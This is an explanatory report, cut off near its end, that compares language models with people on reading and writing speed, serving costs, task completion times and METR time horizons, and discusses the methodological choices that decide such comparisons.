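# How language models compare with humans in speed, breadth, numbers and reasoning quality

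## Three ways to exceed a human mind, and how to compare a model with a person

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. Since ChatGPT brought such programs to the public in late 2022, researchers have compared them with people at exam questions, programming, medical diagnosis and mathematical proof. The same systems do far better than people on some measures and worse on others.

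On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several checkers. Three days after that, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a test of 544 questions that most people can answer. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Models from more than one company get it wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a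 single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Kelly's team built the test from questions that some model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail easy questions in general, though they do still fail some.

Nobody can answer the question "are models smarter than people?" until it specifies a kind of superiority, a model, and the people to compare it with.

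### Speed, numbers and quality

The usual terms for the ways one mind can exceed another come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished three forms of superintelligence in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018).

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes the standard example, a simulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

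A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A scientific field is also a system of many minds, but a much less capable one.

A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The analogy is with the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would presumably not work out algebra even with a hundred years to spend on it and a thousand other chimpanzees to help.

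*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains the distinction through baking. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. The guide also shows how speed differs from numbers, using the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one of them would alone. Quality is harder to measure than speed or numbers because it has no obvious unit, so nobody can say what "ten times smarter" means. In practice, researchers assess quality by setting tasks and comparing the results with what people produce. Even if the three terms are clear, the forms they describe may not be separate in practice.

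### How a language model runs

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights, using enormous amounts of text and then practice tasks, until the program's output is good. People then use the finished model, which is called inference, and the weights normally stay fixed. A human worker, by contrast, changes slightly with every job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", from the text in front of the model at that moment.

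A language model receives text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, rather than as the letters a human reader sees. This explains one or two oddities, such as bad spelling in its output.

The chunking is the more likely cause. Burnell and colleagues describe it as a lossy way of taking in text and connect it with models' trouble with spelling.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the question, any documents and its own answer so far. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own text. Because a model's weights are a file, a company can start as many instances as its computers can run. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that memory can be copied as well as code, so a hundred instances can begin from the same half-finished piece of work.

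A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate thinking before it answers, which uses extra tokens and so takes longer and costs more money. An agent is a model that acts in steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until the task is done. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible by supplying the tools, the instructions and some way of keeping notes. It may also start more instances of the model to help.

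### Which machine, and which human

"The model" in a headline comparison can mean a single instance answering from its weights alone, the same model inside a harness, or every copy a company can run at once. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts, which may also be hard to separate. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, so adding a tool can make an unchanged model seem more intelligent. They therefore propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, its score is a poor measure of what it remembers, and people who took the quiz without a browser are not a fair baseline.

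All the copies of a model together are more naturally compared with a large group of people than with one person. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, allow that a single superintelligent system might consist of millions of instances, and they require it to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. That standard seems right, because comparing all the instances with one radiologist would mostly measure how many instances there are.

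The human standard can vary at least as much. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar standard that can be measured. They would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report the percentage that a system outperforms. Even the 99th percentile of that sample is far below the best in the world at anything specialised, since a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to contain a leading number theorist. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues describe a much higher bar, which is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The bar includes a date because people with better tools do better work, so a human standard without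 one keeps changing. In the extreme case, the humans could build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

Specialists and teams fall between these poles, and the conditions of the test matter as much as the job title. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists, the journal had picked the cases for being extreme, and the researchers did not let the physicians use a search engine or consult a colleague. The result is valid for unaided generalists, but it is much weaker evidence about a hospital, where physicians can look things up and consult colleagues.

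The bias can also run the other way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), some of the human scores came from people who had access to AI tools, which may have raised those scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, therefore asks developers to state how long the people had and what resources they could use. Preferably, developers would also state how the testers motivated them, since bored volunteers, like badly prompted models, perform below their ability.

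### What to hold fixed

Time is the most obvious thing to equalise, and the amount allowed can decide which side scores higher. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. Given 32 hours, the humans outscored the agents two to one. Margondai and colleagues report both figures from Stanford's AI Index. Quoting only the two-hour result would have been accurate but badly misleading. Those agents are long obsolete, so the figures are no guide to how current ones perform.

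Cost is harder to compare, because people disagree about what to count. Margondai and colleagues object to a popular claim that models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. The claim counts the cost of inference but leaves out the human work of specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into the work that follows.

The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them do is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 0.8 and four attempts, these are 99.8 percent and 41 percent, for the same model on the same task. Which figure is relevant depends on whether something can pick out a successful attempt. Lean's proof checker can, so a thousand failed proofs use up only computing time. A system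 that answers customers unsupervised has no such check, so every attempt reaches a customer.

An invented task, with made-up numbers, shows how much these choices affect the result. An examiner plants twenty contradictions in a sixty-page lease and counts how many the model and the person each find.

| Choice that changes | Machine | Human | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | One instance, one run: 12 | Property lawyer, full day: 16 | Human |
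| Machine | Same model in a harness that works clause by clause: 17 | Property lawyer, full day: 16 | Machine |
| Human | One instance, one run: 12 | Median adult, full day: 7 | Machine |
| Time | One instance, finished in three minutes: 12 | Property lawyer, one hour: 9 | Machine |
| Attempts | Twenty runs, findings pooled: 18 | Property lawyer, full day: 16 | Machine |

Each of the lower rows changes one thing and reverses the result, and another change can reverse it again just as easily. If three lawyers spent a day on the lease and found 19 contradictions, they would beat the model in its harness. If the one-hour limit stayed and only the contradictions that the instance found in all five runs counted, say 8, the single lawyer would win again. The pooled runs would also produce many false alarms, which someone, probably a lawyer, would have to check.

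### Jagged profiles

Even with all of these choices fixed, a comparison covers only one task. Results vary a great deal across tasks, and this pattern is commonly called "jagged". Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, after an experiment with 758 consultants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that consultants with a model did much better on tasks within the model's abilities and worse on a task of similar difficulty outside them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

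"Jagged" describes a model's set of scores, one per ability, measured against a human scale. The scale ranks tasks by how hard people find them, and a model's performance does not follow that ranking. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports a small-scale example. AI reviewers of statistical analyses could check whether a particular curve was correctly computed, but not whether the author had interpreted a flat curve sensibly. Fewer than 40 percent of the weaknesses that humans had confirmed turned up independently in any AI review, and most of what the AI reviewers found was missing from the human reviews. An overall verdict on which side reviewed better would leave out most of this information.

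A single overall score cannot show how uneven a system's abilities are. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the 99th percentile of people on nine of them and the 5th on the last would average 89.6, almost the same as a system at the 90th percentile on all ten. Yet Burnell and colleagues would expect the uneven system to fail at some real tasks that most people manage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, arguing that a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

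Averages can also mislead because users encounter a model's weak areas more often than a count of those areas suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the things the model knows, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the 8-metre spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the distance on the longer ones.

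That last step is partly an assumption, since nothing guarantees that developers improve all abilities evenly, but some measurements support it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape, though their overall levels differed. General knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system, and planning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest.

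## How fast models read and write

Speed is easier to measure than numbers or quality, because people and models both read and write words, which anyone can count and time.

### Human rates

The best data on human speed are for reading. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies covering 18,573 people and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, and fiction, which has shorter words, at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. Textbooks had long given 300 as the norm, partly because of classic experiments in which university students had under two minutes to read paragraphs at primary-school level.

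Speech is slower. People read aloud at about 183 words per minute, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180.

One limit on reading speed is the eye, which takes in about seven letters at each pause and pauses about four times a second, or 280 words per minute. But Brysbaert also notes that reading rates match the fastest speech people can follow, so the limit may come from understanding language rather than seeing it. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites studies in which listeners still understood speech well at up to 275 words per minute. Speed-reading courses promise over 1,000 words per minute, which earlier researchers judged impossible without a severe loss of understanding. Education Progress puts the maximum for any reader at about 800, even with print at the best size.

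Typing is slower still, and the figures are rougher. A fast professional types about 120 words per minute, and an ordinary computer user perhaps 50 when copying text. Someone composing from scratch may average 20 or fewer, including pauses.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether the task is typing, perceiving or memorising, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. For typing, the rate is characters per second multiplied by the information in each character. English carries roughly one bit per character, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so typing ten characters a second gives about 10 bits per second.

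Many people find the number absurdly low. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, each eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour. Each cone delivers some 270 bits per second, for a total of around 1.6 billion per eye. Zheng and Meister reply that the information a person takes in is a different quantity from what the person does with it. The reply is fair, but it means that the estimate describes output on a task and is weak evidence about how much the brain is doing. For a typist, it includes only what changes the text, so it leaves out blinking, twitching and pressing a key harder, as well as sitting upright and listening for the doorbell. An older estimate in *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less, which is up to ten times higher but still tiny compared with what the eyes deliver.

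### Current speeds

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens per second on its highest effort setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 4,600 words per minute.

Other models and services are faster. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists that small Google model at 327 tokens per second, though the model scores only 12 on Artificial Analysis' index of ability, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the highest figure for a large model, up to 750 tokens per second for selected customers using GPT-5.6 Sol.

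| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of silent reading (238) | Multiple of speech (160) | Multiple of typing (50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 103 | 4,600 | 19 | 29 | 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode at its maximum | 258 | 11,600 | 49 | 72 | 232 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 327 | 14,700 | 62 | 92 | 294 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast at its maximum | 750 | 33,800 | 142 | 211 | 675 |

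The figures in the fast-mode and Ultrafast rows come from the sellers. Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates speed on 3 November 2026, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It now divides the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning, by the total time from sending the request to receiving the last token. Its earlier figure left out the wait for the first token. The 45 tokens per second it listed for GPT-6 Astra in September is therefore not comparable with Fable's 103.

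For someone waiting for a reply, the effective speed is much lower. At its highest effort, Fable 5.2 took an average of 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, because it writes out hidden thinking first. A 1,000-word answer would then take about another 13 seconds, for an overall speed of about 245 words per minute, barely faster than Brysbaert's average reader. Lower effort settings shorten the wait, which ranges from 19 to 60 seconds for Gemini 4 Neon depending on the setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google*, a listing of the models available through Google.

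Language models read far faster than people. The research group Epoch AI sent models prompts of various lengths, made up mostly of old books, and measured how long each model took to produce the first token of its reply. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 15.1 seconds for a prompt of 850,000 tokens. That is roughly 640,000 words, somewhat more than *War and Peace*, and would take a person 45 hours at 238 words per minute. The model read about 2.5 million words per minute, more than 10,000 times the human rate.

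### Why reading is faster than writing

Sol read about 56,000 tokens per second, while the leading models write tens or hundreds per second. The speeds differ because computers process reading and writing differently.

A model is a stack of layers, each with its own weights. To process a token, the chip fetches a layer's weights from memory, uses them in a calculation and passes the result to the next layer. All of a prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can fetch each layer's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. Engineers call this phase prefill. With a long enough prompt, the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads.

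A model must write (decode) one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip fetches the model's weights again and does comparatively little arithmetic with them. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, therefore describes decoding as "memory-bound".

This gives a rough ceiling on the speed of a single reply:

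maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. In a "mixture of experts" model, a common design, each token uses only some of the weights, called the active weights. A model with 50 billion active weights, each stored in one byte, must read 50 gigabytes for every token. Epoch AI lists the memory bandwidth of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips as 576 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes per second per chip. At that rate, one chip could produce at most 8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 tokens per second.

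Dividing the same model among all 72 chips raises the ceiling to 11,520. Real services run far below that because the chips have to exchange results at every layer, which takes time however fast the memory is. Epoch AI's model of inference costs includes this delay. In it, the speed of a language model that uses all its weights for every token grows only with about the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of weights, so eight times the bandwidth would double the speed and four times the weights would halve it.

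In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one during prefill, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. Extra tokens therefore take longer to process when the prompt is already very long. Epoch AI saw this in OpenAI's models. An extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to GPT-5.6 Sol's response time when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long, and 0.32 seconds when it was a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the extra time was about 0.13 seconds at either length. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic uses a design that avoids most of the comparisons.

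### Getting more out of each reading of the weights

Most ways of speeding up a model, or of making it cheaper, spread each reading of the weights over more tokens.

Batching lets a chip fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to the next token of many customers' replies. Podcast Digest's *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served*, a summary of an interview with the chip designer Reiner Pope, says each step takes as long as the slower of the arithmetic and the reading from memory. The arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of requests. The reading includes the weights, which all the requests share, and a separate stored record of each conversation so far. While reading is slower than the arithmetic, an extra request adds only the time needed to read its own record.

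Batching greatly increases a rack's total output without speeding up any single reply. In an example from the blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a rack handles about 2,000 requests at once, at 64 steps per second. It produces about 128,000 tokens per second in total, and each customer receives 64 per second.

Speculative decoding speeds up individual replies. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, much as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the correct guesses and redoes the rest. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports that this doubles the speed with no change in quality. The gain depends on the text, because boilerplate is easier to guess than an unusual argument. Artificial Analysis uses varied prompts for this reason.

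Specialised chips can ease the memory limit. Cerebras (2026), whose hardware runs OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory next to the processing cores. The memory delivers 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times the bandwidth of one GB200 chip. GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras places different layers on different wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. OpenAI says this mode runs at up to 14 times its standard speed. The speedup is far smaller than the difference in bandwidth, presumably because steps other than reading weights now take up most of the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls showing a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, running at 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in October 2024.

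Diffusion-style text models generate a block of tokens together instead of one token at a time. They start with blanks or random tokens and revise the whole block over several passes. If a block of 256 tokens takes 16 passes, each reading of the weights yields 16 tokens on average. One such model, Inception's Mercury 2.5, was among the two fastest on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in autumn 2026. The top places for ability went to slower models.

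### Why faster service costs more

A provider can speed up replies by putting fewer of them in each batch, but then fewer customers share the cost of reading the weights. In a made-up example, reading the weights takes 5 milliseconds per step, and reading each customer's record adds 0.01 milliseconds.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
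| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 25 ms | 40 | 80,000 |
| 500 | 10 ms | 100 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 5 ms | 200 | 200 |

Cutting the number of simultaneous requests from 2,000 to 500 makes each reply 2.5 times as fast but reduces the provider's total output by three eighths, so it would have to charge 1.6 times as much per token to earn the same. Cutting from 500 to one only doubles the speed again and makes each token 250 times as expensive. Real systems face a similar trade-off, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* compares servers by plotting total output against the speed of each request.

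Below a certain speed, a provider saves nothing by slowing a model down further. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory and can read all of it in 23 milliseconds, or 43 times a second. Running fewer than 43 steps a second would mean reading some of the same data twice for one token.

Customers can pay for this trade-off with Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode, which costs twice as much as standard service for up to 2.5 times the speed. Standard service is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic describes fast mode as the same model with the same quality, configured to favour speed over cost efficiency. *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page about an older model from the reseller Vercel, says that fast mode gives each request more computing power. That is consistent with smaller batches, but neither company explains the method.

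At 103 tokens per second, a 10,000-token output takes 97 seconds and costs 40 cents. At the full fast-mode speed, it takes 39 seconds and costs 80 cents. Excluding input costs, the customer pays about $25 for each hour of waiting saved. That is cheap if a software engineer is waiting for the output, but pointless if the job runs overnight. Anthropic similarly recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. The premium has fallen quickly. When Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, customers paid six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

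### A token is not a thought

The ratio of 93 between Fable 5.2 and a typist does not show that the model thinks 93 times as fast, for reasons involving both.

The figure of 93 compares a model's thinking and writing together with a person's writing alone. A reasoning model writes out much of its thinking as tokens, which Artificial Analysis counts, whereas people do most of their thinking without writing anything. A chess player, for example, may consider a position for ten minutes before moving one piece, and a measure of typing speed would capture almost none of that thinking.

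Tokens also vary widely in difficulty and importance, but a model spends roughly the same computation on a closing bracket as on the word that decides whether a proof works. Speculative decoding is good evidence that many tokens are easy to predict, since it works only if a small model can correctly guess a large share of what the large model would write.

Measuring speed in bits, as Zheng and Meister do, does not account for quality either, because a page of fluent nonsense contains about as many bits as a page of correct argument. At one bit per character, Fable's 103 tokens per second come to about 460 bits per second, or about 46 times their figure for humans. Such speed ratios are a decent guide for work that mostly consists of producing text, such as a routine translation. For anything that takes thought, the useful comparison is how long a model and a person each need to reach a result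 of the same quality.

### Fast reading and comprehension

Reading speed raises a similar problem, because a human reading rate is also roughly a rate of comprehension, while a model's input speed is only a processing rate. People slow down when a text is hard, and they stop understanding it if they read much faster than normal. Epoch AI switched reasoning off and told the models to reply only "OK", so GPT-6.1 Sol would have taken the same 15 seconds whether or not it could have answered any questions about the books.

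There is much less evidence on comprehension than on speed. Dataconomy's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model, released in May 2026, scored 69.3 percent on LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. It got nearly a third of the test wrong even though it had processed all of the text. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. The score is reported without a human result on the same questions, and people also forget a good deal of a long document, so it doesn't show whether models or people understand more.

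Companies' default settings for their own products are indirect evidence of how well models comprehend long inputs. GPT-5.6 models accept up to 1.05 million tokens, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default condenses its context before it reaches 272,000. Epoch AI notes that senior OpenAI staff have publicly advised against raising that limit. The reason could be weaker comprehension of long inputs, but it could also be cost, since OpenAI charges double for input once a request passes 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, by contrast, lets the Claude 5 models use a full million tokens by default, at the same price per token throughout.

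## How long models take to finish a whole task

Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens per second at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis ran it on its Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests that includes programming, scientific questions and office work, and found that each task takes 44.1 minutes and costs $26.54 on average. The median time for comparable models is 12.9 minutes. In 44 minutes at full speed, Fable could write about 270,000 tokens, or 200,000 words. Hardly any of these tasks can need an answer that long, so writing the answer must take very little of the time.

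### Where the time goes

The time between giving a model a task and having a usable result has several parts:

completion time = waiting + thinking + writing + tool runs + retries + human checking

Waiting includes any time in a queue and the time the model needs to read its input. Fable takes almost four minutes to begin an answer because of its thinking. A faster model doesn't shorten tool runs, so if a program's tests take ten minutes, the model still has to wait ten minutes for them. The 44.1 minutes are inference time, which excludes any time a customer would spend checking the result.

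An agent repeats some of these parts many times, and engineers call each repetition a turn. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort averaged 36.2 minutes and 103 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, one of the tests in the index. The older Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 24.1 minutes and 55 turns. Opus 5 took about 21 seconds per turn, compared with 26 for Opus 4.8, but it took 50 percent longer to finish because it used more turns.

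Completion times can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and that GPT-5.6 Sol needs about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6 percent to 65.7 percent. OpenAI changed the harness, the software that runs the model, at the same time. On another test, the new model and harness together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the old combination.

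### Agents and people on the same task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. METR does not give an exact ratio because it varies with the task, the harness and the company that runs the model.

METR attributes the difference mainly to agents taking fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a programmer would work through several versions, and they need to look up fewer things. The other reason is that many agents write code much faster than people do. Even so, finishing a task several times faster is a much smaller advantage than the ratio of 93 between Fable's output speed and a typist's.

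The comparison somewhat favors the agents. METR's human professionals are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and METR thinks that someone who already knew the work would often need less time. The comparison also covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out the time spent on failed ones.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a job takes a person two hours and an agent 20 minutes. The agent succeeds half the time, and a person needs 30 minutes to check each attempt. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the job takes two attempts on average, or 100 minutes. Although the agent works six times as fast as the person, the job gets done only 1.2 times as fast. Checking takes up one hour of the 100 minutes, so the person still saves an hour of work. With an automatic check that takes no time, the average would fall to 40 minutes.

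Checking can also cost more than the task itself. If the checker earns $150 an hour, 11 minutes of checking costs slightly more than the average Fable task.

Retrying is less useful in practice than in the example because real attempts are not independent. METR looked at GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always failed would only have added to the delay.

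### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement is an agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. Agents then attempt every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as:

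chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

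| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6's two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length lowers the odds of success by about a third. The same curve would put Opus 4.6's 99 percent horizon at about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could change the result.

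A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, measured by how long they take humans. It does not measure how long the agent takes or how long it can work alone. Two agents that solve the same tasks get the same horizon even if one takes five times as long, provided both stay within METR's limits on time and tokens. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

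Measuring tasks by how long they take humans is reasonable because that time predicts which tasks agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a strong relationship and suggested that agents had more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. But difficulty for AI systems does not rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the systems. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

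### Horizons beyond 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and most took eight hours or less. METR later expanded the set, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could do almost all of it. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50 percent at a length with few or no tasks, and results on a handful of tasks can move that point a long way.

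Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The upper end of the figure's confidence interval is more than ten times the lower end.

METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. METR's first estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. The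 update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, where models remain weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The rate of growth is better established than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too high or too low. METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts, which makes tasks that some professionals failed look shorter than they should. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

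### Budgets at which people overtake agents

A time horizon also does not measure cost. METR (2026) notes that the method gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off, which does not work if more spending keeps improving the results. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if time horizons and costs both triple each year, the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's stays the same. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the best agents become less competitive even as their time horizons lengthen.

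Researchers can often plot the quality of open-ended work against the time or money spent on it, for both people and agents. METR did this in RE-Bench, whose seven tasks included making a program run faster. The agents of 2024 scored higher than human experts after two hours, but the experts scored higher after 32. Each expert worked for eight hours, so the 32-hour human score combined several people's attempts.

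METR (2026) later measured this kind of crossover with what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. Measuring in dollars lets METR add together wages, tokens and the computing used for experiments.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours to make training 1 percent faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The contributors said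 most of their time went into ideas that did not work.

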